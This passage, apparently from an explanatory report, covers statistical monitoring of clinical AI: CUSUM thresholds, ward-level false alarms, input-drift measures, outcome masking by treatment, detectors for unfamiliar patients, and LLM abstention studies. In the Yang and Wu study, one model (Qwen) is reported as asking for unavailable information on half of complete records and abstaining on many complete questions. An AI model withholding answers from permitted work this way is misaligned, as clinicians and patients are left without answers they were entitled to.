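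All this depends on knowing the baseline flag rate. If this hospital's ordinary rate is 6%, it averages 24 flags a day, and the CUSUM rises by about 0.08 a day even when nothing is wrong. It will eventually signal, and will do so again after every reset. The hospital has to measure its own rate over a period with no known problems, because its calibration cases may keep that rate above or below the nominal 5%. It may also have to allow for weekends and seasons. Feng and colleagues suggest doing this by modelling the expected value and charting departures from it.

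### One ward or the whole hospital

A ward with 28 patients will average 1.4 flags a day at the 5% rate. The chance of five or more in a day is 1.2%, so a ward manager who sees that many has some reason to suspect a problem. But the hospital has 14 wards, so by chance alone one of them will have five or more flags in a day about once every six days.

The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the tolerated probability of a false alarm by the number of charts. If the hospital accepts a 1% chance per day of a false alarm across all 14 wards, each ward gets 1%/14 = 0.07%, which requires a limit of seven flags. The last column below shows how much harder a higher limit makes it to detect a rise to 20% in one ward's flag rate.

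| Flags on one ward in a day | Chance on a given ward at 5% | Average interval across 14 wards | Chance on a ward at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 1.2% | 6 days | 69% |
| 6 or more | 0.23% | 31 days | 50% |
| 7 or more | 0.036% | 196 days | 32% |

CUSUM charts need a similar correction when each ward has its own. *A Quantum Speedup in Localizing Transmission Loss Change in Optical Networks* (2025) derives a bound that applies here. With k independent charts and a threshold of h, the average time to the first false alarm on any of them is at least e^h/(k + 1). For 14 wards and a threshold of 5, that minimum is e^5/15 = 148/15, or about ten days. To bring it back to 148 days, the hospital must raise each ward's threshold by ln(15) = 2.7, to 7.7.

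How quickly each chart detects a rise depends on how the rise is spread across wards. If the rate goes from 5% to 7% everywhere, a ward's CUSUM gains only about 0.11 a day and takes roughly 47 days to reach the threshold of 5, or 73 days to reach the corrected threshold of 7.7. The hospital-wide chart takes three or four days. But if one ward rises to 20% and the rest stay at 5%, the hospital's daily count rises only from 20 to about 24 and crosses the fixed limit on about 3% of days. A CUSUM on that ward, with weights for 5% against 20%, gains 3.9 a day and reaches the corrected threshold in about two days. Hospitals should therefore use the hospital-wide chart to detect small, general rises and the ward charts to detect large, local ones.

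A limit on daily flags also has to reflect ward size. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* stresses that a fair comparison has to account for the number of patients each unit treats. At a 5% flag rate, a 40-bed ward has five or more flags on 4.8% of days and a 12-bed ward on 0.02%. A single limit of five would therefore generate false alarms on the large ward and almost never signal on the small one. The CUSUM adjusts for size automatically, because each unflagged patient lowers the total slightly.

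### The same patients every day

The calculations so far assume that each day brings 400 new pieces of evidence, but most of today's patients were in the hospital yesterday. If the system flagged a woman on Monday because of a rare chronic disease, it will probably flag her on Tuesday for the same reason.

Suppose every patient stays five days and a flag lasts for the whole stay. The hospital then admits 80 patients a day and expects four of them to be flagged. If one day it happens to admit eight extra patients who get flags, the daily count rises from 20 to 28 for five days, the CUSUM gains about 7.5, and the chart signals. Because the chart counts each of these patients five times, false alarms will be more frequent than the 148-day guarantee implies.

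A simple solution is to chart each patient once, for example by whether her first score after admission carries a flag. The observations are then close to independent, but there are 80 a day instead of 400. A rise from 5% to 7% adds only 0.30 a day to the total, and the chart takes about 17 days to signal instead of three or four. This is an extreme case, because real flags come and go during a stay, but it shows how much of the apparent speed can come from counting the same patients repeatedly.

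The baseline flag rate is also uncertain. A quiet month produces 12,000 scores. If these were independent, the standard error on a 5% rate would be 0.2 percentage points, but they come from only 2,400 patients, which raises it to 0.44 points. The hospital could therefore set up its chart for 5% when its true rate is 5.5% or 6%.

### How many unfamiliar patients it takes

A chart of flags can only detect what the flags respond to, and most flags in this hospital fall on familiar patients. Suppose a new disease appears and the system flags 80% of patients who have it, which would be a good detector. If N of the 400 patients have the disease, the expected number of flags is

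0.05(400 − N) + 0.8N = 20 + 0.75N

The hospital designed its chart for a flag rate of 7%, or 28 flags. To reach that rate, N must be 10.7, so about 11 patients with the new disease must be in the hospital on an average day. Even then, more than two thirds of the flags are on familiar patients. If the detector flags only 20% of patients with the new disease, 53 of them must be in the hospital to reach the same rate.

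With two such patients a day, the hospital expects 1.6 flags on them and 19.9 on everyone else. About 7% of the flags are true, and the flag rate is 5.4%. The CUSUM total rises only on days with more than about 24 flags, so it tends to fall back to zero. It may signal eventually, but not much sooner than it would by chance.

Lowering the threshold would not help much, because false flags far outnumber true ones. The hospital would do better to look for features that flagged patients share. A doctor may notice two patients with the same odd combination of liver results and a recent trip abroad long before the total number of flags clearly rises. The chart is suited to detecting changes that affect many patients at once, such as a new analyser, but it is a poor way to find the first cases of a new disease.

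### Inputs, scores, overrides and outcomes

A hospital can chart measures besides the flag rate. They differ in how soon the data arrive and which failures they would miss.

| What the hospital charts | Typical delay | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as temperatures or missing tests | Hours | A changed relation between the data and the disease |
| Scores and alerts | Hours | Changes that cancel out; whether patients are sicker or the model is misfiring |
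| Low-confidence flags | Hours | Unfamiliar patients who look ordinary, or are few |
| Overrides by clinicians | Hours to days | Errors that clinicians accept; patients for whom no alert appeared |
| Confirmed outcomes | Days to months | Errors that treatment has hidden; diagnoses nobody made |

Charts of inputs can reveal changes that flags on single patients cannot. A temperature of 39 degrees is not unusual enough to trigger a flag, but if the share of patients with that temperature doubles, a chart of temperatures will show it. Feng and colleagues point out that hospitals can start such charts without waiting for outcomes. However, a hospital with 66 separate charts has the same problem of chance alarms as one with 14 wards, and charts that combine many inputs may be poor at detecting a change in one of them.

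Small daily samples make this worse. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, took daily samples from a census dataset with no change in it and applied the population stability index, a measure common in banking. The index sorts values into bins and compares each bin's share with its past share. At the standard alarm level of 0.2, it raised an alarm on all 30 days with samples of 50 cases a day, and on none with samples of 400.

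With ten bins, random scatter alone produces an average index of about 9 divided by the daily number of cases. That is 0.02 for 400 cases, 0.18 for 50 and 0.32 for a ward with 28. At the usual alarm level, a ward that small would have an alarm almost every day. Singh's advice on correcting for many tests is less reliable. He reports that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms for three other measures, but his detailed tables give identical counts with and without it.

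An alarm about inputs also does not show that the model has become less accurate. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises existing monitors of this type for offering no guarantee against alarms on harmless changes. It proposes a method based on disagreement between models, which provides this guarantee under certain assumptions about how the data change. Without outcome data, though, a hospital may be unable to check those assumptions.

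Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, want hospitals to treat these as two separate questions. One test asks whether the data now have the same distribution as before. Another asks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount, τ, which the hospital chooses on clinical grounds. If M is a measure such as accuracy, the second test starts from the assumption that

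M before − M now ≤ τ

and signals only if the new data are hard to reconcile with it. The tolerance matters because, with enough patients, a test for any difference at all will eventually find one that is too small to affect anybody's care. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment, so even one well-specified test would be an advance for many products.

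They also argue that such tests are a better foundation for monitoring than conformal p-values, because patients in a real hospital are rarely exchangeable. This criticism is fair, but it also applies to their own tests, which assume that patients within each period are independent. Repeated scores of the same people violate that assumption. They acknowledge that they have not yet extended the framework to data that are dependent over time.

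To test the model's performance, the hospital needs confirmed diagnoses, which accumulate slowly. Suppose 3% of the hypothetical hospital's 80 daily admissions have sepsis, or 2.4 a day, and the model has been catching 60% of these cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the hospital needs about 150 confirmed cases. That takes about nine weeks, plus the time to confirm each diagnosis.

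Checking a model against a substitute outcome that is known sooner can shorten the wait. Feng and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts 30-day survival, which a hospital could check against five-day survival. A substitute too weak to prove that a drug works can be good enough here, because a false alarm leads only to an investigation. Dolin and colleagues mention laboratory results and billing codes as substitutes for a diagnosis, but warn that these may be noisy and become less reliable over time. A change in billing rules could make it look as if the model's performance had declined.

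If accuracy falls, the reason may be unclear. The hospital may have more patients of a type that was always hard to assess, or the same readings may now indicate a different risk. Feng and colleagues recommend methods that compare the original model with one refitted to recent patients, because these detect only the second kind of change. For a complex model, they suggest applying the comparison to a simple formula that converts the model's scores into risks.

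### When treatment hides the outcome

When staff act on a model's alerts and prevent the predicted outcome, the model appears less accurate. Suppose a system raises alerts for 100 patients, 30 of whom would go into septic shock without extra treatment. Its positive predictive value is 30%. Staff treat all 100 with antibiotics and prevent 20 of the 30 cases. Only ten patients then go into shock, so the positive predictive value calculated from the records is 10%. If staff respond faster the next year and prevent 25 cases, the figure falls to 5%, although the model's predictions are as good as before.

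*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022), which Feng wrote with a different group that included FDA researchers, examines the obvious remedy of checking the model only on patients who did not receive the extra treatment. These patients mostly have low scores, so overall measures such as the area under the curve misrepresent how the model performs on all patients.

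The proposed solution is to compare patients with the same predicted risk. If doctors decide whom to treat from the score alone, the untreated patients with a predicted risk of 20% are typical of all patients with that score, and about 20% of them should go into shock. A rate of 30% would indicate that the model now underestimates the risk.

Doctors, however, usually have information that the score leaves out. They may treat the patients who look worst, so that only 14% of the untreated ones go into shock and the estimate is six points too low. If that bias stays constant, monitoring can still detect a change in risk. A rise in the estimate from 14% to 20% would correctly show that the underlying risk has gone up by six points.

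This condition is hard to meet in a hospital. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues describe TREWS, a sepsis warning system whose users' earlier experience with it affected how likely they were to respond to its alerts. As doctors come to trust such a system, they may treat patients they would previously have watched. The bias then changes, and the chart may signal even though the model has not deteriorated. High trust also leaves few untreated patients with high scores, so a real deterioration takes longer to detect.

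The method did work on one set of real records, when Feng, Gossmann and colleagues applied it to a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The chart signalled during the COVID-19 pandemic for a fixed version of the calculator, while a version that they continually retrained stayed well calibrated.

A randomised comparison, in which the hospital hides the output for a random selection of patients and compares the predictions with their outcomes, would avoid most of these assumptions. Feng, Phillips and colleagues call this the best approach statistically but say that its ethics need examination. If the system prevents deaths, hiding its output could lead to some. Abstention offers a limited alternative, because the system can record a score that it withholds from staff. The patient's outcome is then a cleaner test of the model, since the score can't have influenced treatment,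 but this works only for patients whom the system flags.

### Choosing a limit by its costs

Thresholds of three standard deviations and a CUSUM value of 5 are conventions. They don't account for the harm caused by a day's delay or the work created by a false alarm. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe an alternative in which a hospital would choose the rule that minimises the expected delay plus a penalty for false alarms.

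A rough version is easy to calculate for the invented hospital. Suppose that a lasting change occurs once a year, that a false alarm costs F, and that each day of undetected change costs C. With a threshold of b, false alarms occur at most about e^−b times a day, and each change goes undetected for about b/1.506 days. The average daily cost is then approximately

F × e^−b + C × b/(1.506 × 365)

which is smallest when b = ln(550 × F/C).

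| Cost of a day's delay, in false alarms | Best threshold | Days to signal | Minimum average interval between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 1,374 days |
| 4 | 4.9 | 3.3 | 137 days |
| 40 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 14 days |

A threshold of 5 is therefore about right if a day's delay is as bad as four false alarms. Changing that ratio a hundredfold changes the delay by only about three days, but it changes the interval between false alarms a hundredfold. A hospital that is unsure how to weigh delays against false alarms can therefore choose a somewhat higher threshold with little added delay.

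The estimate of C will be crude, because nobody knows beforehand whether the next change will be harmless or deadly. This is the best argument for a conventional limit, which requires no guesses about harm and lets hospitals compare their results. But a conventional limit still implies a judgement about consequences, one that no one has to defend.

*KAISEN* (2026), which describes a tool for checking whether clinical risk models treat groups of patients fairly, reports tests of CUSUM thresholds of four, six and eight standard deviations but recommends no default. It advises hospitals to weigh the clinical harm from late detection against the work of reviewing false alarms. It also advises them to set a target false-alarm rate in advance, calibrate the threshold on their own patients during a stable period, and recalibrate it when the population changes. The paper warns that average detection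 delays make strict thresholds look better than they are, because the averages leave out changes that the chart never detected.

Fixing the target in advance keeps much of the benefit of a conventional limit, since nobody can argue for a higher threshold once the chart has crossed it. Recalibration needs more care, because a hospital that recalibrates whenever its patients change may build the change that the chart should have detected into the baseline. The hospital should first confirm that the model still works for the new patients.

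The hospital can also set different thresholds for different responses. Reading through the day's flagged cases takes little effort, and a threshold of 3 would prompt this review after about two days, with false alarms on average at least 20 days apart. Switching the model off deprives every patient of it, so that should require a higher threshold or evidence other than flags.

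## Tests on stored cases: do systems recognise what they have not seen?

The invented hospital will notice a new disease sooner if its detector flags a larger share of the affected patients. Nobody can measure that share before the disease appears, so researchers estimate it on stored records. They leave a known disease out of the training data, then check whether the system flags cases of it as unfamiliar.

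### How a held-out test works

Suppose a developer has the records of 20,000 intensive-care patients, 600 of whom have epilepsy. She sets those 600 aside, along with 3,000 of the others, and builds the model and its detector from the remaining 16,400. The detector gives each of the 3,600 test patients a strangeness score. If the detector works, the patients with epilepsy mostly score higher than the other 3,000. She could set aside a hospital, an age group or a type of admission in the same way.

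Researchers usually report the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a held-out patient gets a higher strangeness score than a familiar one. An AUC below 0.5, the level expected by chance, means that the detector tends to rate held-out patients as less strange than familiar ones.

A detector with a high AUC can still produce few useful flags. The calculation below assumes that strangeness is normally distributed with the same spread among familiar and unfamiliar patients, that the hospital flags 5% of familiar patients, and that one patient in 100 is unfamiliar.

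| AUC | Share of unfamiliar patients flagged | Share of flags that fall on unfamiliar patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 18% | 4% |
| 0.80 | 32% | 6% |
| 0.90 | 57% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 13% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 16% |

A detector with an AUC of 0.90, which would look good in most papers, misses more than four in ten unfamiliar patients. With an AUC of 0.99, it finds nearly all of them, but five in six flags are still for familiar patients because they are far more common. The AUC does not reflect this because it does not depend on the proportion of patients who are unfamiliar.

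Success with known diseases is also weak evidence about an unknown one. Suppose a detector recognises all ten diseases that its developers held out. Even if the next new disease were a random draw from the same pool, that result would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a detector that fails on a quarter of diseases. A new disease is not a random draw, because doctors already knew the ten well enough to diagnose and record them, and hospitals choose their routine measurements largely for their usefulness with known diseases. The developers may also have tried several detectors and kept the one that did best on those ten.

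The test also doesn't match what a ward needs, because it scores detectors on how well they flag patients from the held-out group, whether or not the model's predictions are worse for those patients. If a model that predicts deaths works well for patients with epilepsy, a detector that doesn't flag them gets a poor score even though it does no harm.

### Intensive-care records

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) used hospital records to test methods for recognising unfamiliar patients, and almost every method failed. Their models used the first 48 hours of data to predict whether an intensive-care patient would die in hospital. The data came from two US collections, MIMIC-III (21,139 stays at one Boston hospital) and eICU (38,072 stays at many hospitals). For each measurement, the researchers calculated six statistics, such as the minimum and the mean, over seven stretches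 of the 48 hours, giving 588 inputs.

They tested eight predictive models, including logistic regression, ordinary neural networks and several kinds of ensemble, and used the uncertainty of each model's prediction as the strangeness score. They also tested two methods that assess only how typical the patient's data are. Seven of the eight models predicted deaths about equally well, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.85.

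The first test imitated faulty data. The researchers picked one input, multiplied it by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every test patient, and repeated this for 100 different inputs. Larger errors should be easier to detect, but for most of the predictive models the AUC fell far below 0.5 as the errors grew. These models were more confident about the corrupted records than about the genuine ones, which fits the theorem of Hein and colleagues on networks far from their training data. The two methods that assess typicality did not have this problem. Neither did two of the predictive models, but one of them was slightly worse at predicting deaths than the other networks, and the other was much worse.

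In the second test, the researchers held out groups that medical professionals had helped them choose, including women, men, Black patients, white patients, elective admissions, and patients with kidney failure, epilepsy, thyroid disorders or complicated high blood pressure. None of the methods could reliably tell any of these groups from familiar patients. Only newborns stood out, and they differed from the training patients on a larger share of inputs than any other group.

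The predictive models did especially badly on elective admissions, probably because patients who come in for planned treatment seldom die. The models therefore give them a low risk with high confidence, and a detector based on the model's uncertainty classifies them as familiar, even though the model was not trained on anyone like them.

The third test used one collection for training and the other as the unfamiliar data. Here the typicality methods did best, and a plot of the two collections showed almost no overlap. The lack of overlap may be due to differences in how the hospitals record data as much as to differences between their patients. A detector that flags everybody from another hospital would score well on this test, but it would not help staff there tell which patients' scores to rely on.

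The researchers filled in missing values with the average, which may have made the detectors' task harder. A patient whose lactate nobody had measured would be given an average lactate. The number of measurements was also an input, so some sign of the gap remained. Even so, filling gaps this way partly hides missing data, which is one of the main reasons not to rely on a score.

The study is six years old and newer detectors may do better, but the failure on diagnosis groups probably has more to do with overlapping readings than with outdated networks. Many patients with a thyroid disorder have much the same pulse and blood pressure as other intensive care patients, and no detector can separate groups whose readings overlap completely. Conformal p-values would not have helped either, because they leave the ranking of patients, and therefore the AUC, unchanged.

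### Brain scans and five extra models

Image tests have often used much larger differences between familiar and unfamiliar data. Ulmer and colleagues describe a common set-up in which a network learns to recognise handwritten digits and is then given pictures of clothing. Software that looks for bleeding in the brain will mostly receive brain scans, and an unfamiliar scan may differ from a familiar one only in a small, faint area. Success in telling clothing from digits does not show that a method can detect such small differences.

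A hospital that buys a commercial product usually gets an answer for each scan but no access to the training data or the network's internal features, which most detectors need. A Stanford group built a monitor for this situation, the Ensemble Monitoring Model, described in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025). It consists of five neural networks of different designs, each trained to do the same job as the commercial product, reporting whether a CT scan of the head shows a bleed. The group trained them on 18,370 scans from a public competition and tested the monitor on 2,919 scans from its own hospital.

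The monitor counts how many of the five networks agree with the commercial product and converts the count into one of three confidence levels.

| Commercial product's output | Increased confidence | Similar confidence | Decreased confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 5 agree | 3 or 4 agree | 0, 1 or 2 agree |
| No bleed | 5 agree | 1 to 4 agree | 0 agree |

"Similar" means the output is about as reliable as usual for the product. If confidence is decreased, the radiologist can disregard the output and read the scan in the conventional way. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a later policy paper by Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), describes the possible responses as proceeding with certainty, taking a closer look or seeking a second opinion.

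The rule is much less sensitive when the product reports no bleed. Even if four of the five networks report one, the radiologist gets no warning. The group chose these thresholds with advice from radiologists, after examining the product's accuracy at each level of agreement. Since most scans show no bleed, a rule that warned more readily on negative outputs would produce many more false alarms.

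Checking whether the networks agreed with the product helped identify its errors. The product was wrong on 138 of 1,617 scans (9%) when all five networks agreed with it, and on 454 of 1,302 (35%) when at least one disagreed. Most disagreements were over small bleeds or features that resemble a bleed, such as calcification and tumours.

But the published counts also imply that the product missed 532 of the 1,315 bleeds in the test set, and that 117 of those were also missed by all five networks. A radiologist following the monitor would have been more confident that these 117 patients had no bleed. Fang, Johnston and colleagues acknowledge this danger. Models that learned from similar data make the same mistakes, which is a familiar weakness of ensembles. A new kind of lesion that all six models treated as normal tissue would also get the highest confidence level.

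The usefulness of the warnings depends on how common bleeds are. The group simulated three levels of prevalence. At its own hospital, 35% of inpatient scans showed a bleed, compared with 9% of outpatient scans and 7% of emergency scans. The table below converts the published percentages into approximate numbers per 1,000 scans. A false alarm here is a low-confidence flag on a correct output. The table treats false-alarm rates as shares of all scans because that reading best fits the counts.

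| Share of scans with a bleed | Wrong "bleed" outputs flagged | False alarms on "bleed" outputs | Missed bleeds flagged | False alarms on "no bleed" outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8 | 9 | 23 | 11 |
| 15% | 10 | 5 | 11 | 13 |
| 5% | 11 | 1 | 4 | 14 |

When bleeds are rare, flags on positive outputs work very well because many of those outputs are wrong. Flags on negative outputs work less well. At a prevalence of 5%, about 98% of the product's no-bleed reports are already correct, and the monitor raises 14 false alarms to find four missed bleeds. The paper says that false alarms do not exceed the gains here, but it reports a false-alarm rate of 1.4% and an accuracy gain of 0.41%. The policy paper correctly states that false alarms often outweigh the gains at low prevalence.

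Even that conclusion depends on treating a false alarm and a missed bleed as equally bad. A false alarm takes up some of a radiologist's time, whereas a missed bleed can kill the patient, so three or four unnecessary reviews for each missed bleed found could be well worth doing. That would change if false alarms made radiologists stop paying attention to the flags, which the group also worries about but did not measure.

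The gains are also a best case, because the calculation assumes that a radiologist who reviews a flagged scan always gets it right. Nobody used the monitor to make diagnoses in this study. The policy paper also reports that performance differed by gender, age and racial group, probably because the training data under-represented some patients or did not match those in the test. A hospital therefore has to check the monitor, as well as the product, on its own patients.

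The monitor may also need adjusting for how common the disease is locally. About 41% of its training scans showed bleeds. When only 5% of scans showed bleeds, large networks trained on the full set were worse at finding the product's errors than large networks trained on a quarter of it. The group attributes this to overfitting to the higher prevalence in the training set.

Fang, Johnston and colleagues suggest that a hospital could also track agreement over days or months, so that a change in the usual pattern would reveal a new scanner or a different mix of patients. They did not test this. The hospital would not need confirmed diagnoses to do this, but agreement would stay high if a change misled all six models in the same way.

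### Language models with a vital fact missing

Hospitals have started adding large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to their diagnostic systems. One example is the second program that assesses borderline COMPOSER patients. A held-out test is hard to run on these models because their training text mentions almost every known disease. Researchers instead remove information needed to answer a medical question and check whether the model abstains.

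Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested AI models on about 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Half came from MedQA, which is based on US medical licensing exams, and half from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to find and delete the most important clue in each question. They tested each model with and without the clue, and with and without an option to abstain.

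To check that the deletions mattered, annotators reviewed 49 of the altered questions and judged that a human expert would abstain from answering 38 of them. The model tested on this subset, from Alibaba's Qwen family, abstained on five of those 38 (13%) and on two of the 11 that the annotators considered answerable. With so few questions, its true abstention rate on questions like these 38 could plausibly be from 4% to 28%, but even at 28% it would answer most of the questions it should not.

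In the larger test, a high abstention rate was not necessarily better. These results are for AMBOSS questions, using prompts that included instructions to reason step by step but no worked examples.

| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Abstains with the clue present | Abstains with the clue deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 1% | 3% |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 2% | 8% |
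| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% | 56% | 66% |
| MedGemma 4B | 43% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 42% | 24% | 34% |

Qwen2.5 7B abstained on two thirds of the questions that lacked a vital clue, but it also abstained on more than half of the complete ones. On a ward, it would hand over many patients with complete records to clinicians and still answer for a third of those whose records had a vital gap. GPT-4.1 was the most accurate model in the table and never abstained. Its accuracy fell to 65% when the clue was missing and it could abstain, so it answered about one in three of the altered questions wrongly.

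GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano have abstention rates of exactly zero in every AMBOSS setting, which is suspiciously uniform. The same tables also seem to contain a copying error, since GPT-4o mini's accuracy with the option to abstain is 36.43% both with and without the clue. OpenAI's models probably did seldom abstain, but the exact zeros need checking.

The prompt may also have discouraged abstention, because it stated that only one option was correct and included the instruction "make your best effort and select the correct answer". A hospital would presumably tell its system that a wrong diagnosis is worse than none, but Machcha and colleagues did not test that instruction.

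The researchers also measured doubt with conformal prediction, building for each question a set of answers meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. A larger set means more doubt. They conclude that the option to abstain raises a model's doubt far more than a missing clue does. Part of this effect is arithmetic, because the extra option gives the set one more possible member. For GPT-4.1 nano, the average set grew from 5.71 answers to 6.71, matching the one option added. For Llama 3.1 8B, however, deleting the clue enlarged the set more than adding the option did.

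Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning made little difference to abstention. When the researchers switched on the built-in reasoning mode of the Qwen models, accuracy rose slightly and abstention fell slightly. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model that reasons longer will abstain more often when it should.

When a clue is missing, the correct diagnosis is still among the options, so the case does not represent a new disease. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing for one in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, where they deleted the correct answer and left only wrong ones, plus an option to abstain. They also answered the objection about wording by presenting abstention as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences. The models still rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question. A model that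 picks a diagnosis without seeing the question is unlikely to abstain when a patient has a disease that is not on its list.

Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that the reliability of a model's stated doubt also varies with clinical specialty and type of question. A good result on cardiology questions is therefore a poor reason to rely on the same model's doubt about, for example, neurology questions.

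### Asking for more or handing over

A doctor who lacks a vital fact usually asks for it. If a model can only diagnose or abstain, its abstention doesn't show whether the patient needs one more blood test or a specialist. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) therefore let language models make a diagnosis, ask for one more piece of information, or hand the case to a clinician.

The researchers used 50 synthetic patients from the DDXPlus dataset, covering 49 conditions. They prepared four versions of each patient's record, with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the available information, which made 200 cases. The models were not told how much was missing. If a model requested more information, it got a list of the remaining questions and picked one. The researchers then added the answer from the patient's record, and the model had to either diagnose the patient or hand over the case.

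The three models made very different first choices on identical cases.

| Model | Diagnosis | Request for more information | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65% | 33.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21% | 25.5% |

All three models chose the same action in only 63 of the 200 cases. If a hospital replaced Gemini with GPT in this set-up, the share of cases handed to its doctors would rise from 1.5% to 25.5%, even if the patients stayed the same. On a chart of handovers, the rise would look like a sudden increase in unfamiliar patients. Some of the difference may come from the settings, since Yang and Wu turned off GPT's reasoning and left the other two models on their defaults.

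Even with the full record, Qwen asked for more information in half the cases. The evaluation counts these requests as impossible to fulfil. On a real ward they might be reasonable, because a doctor can nearly always order another test, but a system that asks every time never gives the patient an answer.

Yang and Wu also tested whether Qwen requested useful information. In 105 cases, they compared its diagnoses after it received the item it chose with those after it received a random item. Qwen made a diagnosis in 68% of cases after the chosen item and 57% after a random one. It made a correct diagnosis in 44% and 38% of cases respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About two thirds of its diagnoses were correct either way. The chosen items may have made Qwen more likely to make a diagnosis, but there is no good evidence that they made its diagnoses more accurate.

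For Qwen alone, Yang and Wu then compared the three options with a simple choice between making a diagnosis and abstaining.

| Outcome in 200 cases | Two options | Three options |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| Abstention or handover | 63 | 67 |
| Request that could not be fulfilled | – | 25 |

The version with three options gave 29 fewer diagnoses, including 27 fewer correct ones. Accuracy among the cases it did diagnose fell from 77% to 72%, although withholding more answers should make the remaining ones more reliable. The total number of wrong diagnoses hardly changed, because the three options removed 14 of the original 32 errors but introduced at least 12 in other cases.

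The results look better for complete records, where wrong diagnoses fell from nine in 50 to two, but this was partly because Qwen answered far fewer cases. In half of the 50, it asked for information that did not exist and so gave no diagnosis.

Separate options for asking for information and handing over a case may still be useful. A request for a missing potassium result and a call to a senior doctor put different demands on a ward, and staff need to know which one the system is making. But the experiment shows that a model does not automatically use the extra option well. DDXPlus does not record which action would have been best in each case, so Yang and Wu could count wrong diagnoses but not unnecessary handovers.

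The test also gave the models a closed list of conditions that always included the right one, so it did not measure their response to a disease outside the list. Both experiments leave out many models that a hospital might consider today, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and all of Anthropic's Claude models. Machcha and colleagues tested nothing newer from OpenAI than GPT-4.1, while Yang and Wu tested one current model each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The three models in the second experiment differed so much that a hospital should test the exact model it plans to use, with its own prompt and settings, and repeat the test whenever the supplier replaces the model.

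## Simulated deployments: how well monitors detect a change in patients

Researchers replay old records in date order, as if the system were live, to estimate how long a hospital would take to notice that unfamiliar patients had begun to arrive and whether retraining the model would help. A held-out test shows only whether a detector can pick such patients out of stored records.

### How a replay works

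Suppose a hospital has records from 2015 to 2020. A researcher trains a model on patients admitted up to the end of 2018, freezes it and feeds it the later records day by day. For 10 April 2020, for example, the monitor receives only what staff had entered by that date. The researcher knows when COVID-19 reached the hospital, so she can count the days from then until the monitor's first signal. Signals during the months of 2019 when the patients did not change are false alarms. She can also retrain a second copy of the model after each signal and compare the two copies on the same later patients.

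A single pandemic provides only one measurement of how long a monitor takes to detect a change in patients, which is weak evidence of how long it will take to detect the next one. To get more examples, researchers alter the records, for instance by multiplying every lactate value by five or replacing half the patients with those from another hospital. They can repeat this as often as they like, but the simulated changes are only as realistic as the researchers' guesses about how patients will change.

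*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) distinguishes monitoring a model's accuracy, which requires confirmed outcomes, from monitoring its inputs or outputs, which does not.

### Seven hospitals in Toronto

The Toronto study that found no shift after the troponin upgrade was a replay of this kind. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used the records of 143,049 patients on general medical wards at seven hospitals. Their neural network used 91 items, such as laboratory results and transfusions, to predict each day whether the patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They trained it on data from 2010 to 2018, then replayed the data from March 2019 to August 2020.

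The monitor compared the distribution of the model's predictions in two groups of patients and signalled if they differed by more than chance would explain. The researchers chose this method because it did best on artificial changes, such as added noise. In the replay, the monitor examined the most recent 14 days and moved forward one day at a time. A monitor like this responds only to changes that alter the predictions, which may be why the troponin upgrade produced no signal.

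The researchers detected no shift when they compared the whole COVID-19 pandemic period with the years before it. Using the 14-day window, they did detect shifts in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. A hospital that pooled several months of data could therefore have missed the change. The article gives the month of detection but not the delay in days.

The monitor detected no shift when a model trained at the five academic hospitals was used at the two community hospitals, but it did detect one when a model trained at the community hospitals was used at the academic ones. In the second case, the area under the curve fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over. The researchers suggest that the difference may be related to community hospitals admitting more patients from nursing homes.

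Performance fell most after the changes in BNP and D-dimer testing at one hospital. After the BNP change, the area under the curve fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. For patients with respiratory disease, it fell by 0.12 after each change. These figures need some caution because the error margins come from retraining the model five times with different random starting points, which leaves out the chance variation between small groups of patients. The article also gives conflicting dates for both changes, placing each in 2015 in one sentence and between September 2017 and January 2019 in another.

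### Whether stable accuracy can hide a change

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, replayed 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Mississauga, near Toronto. Their model screened for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. Its average area under the curve barely changed when COVID-19 arrived. A monitor that combined image features with the model's outputs detected the change in patients, but late.

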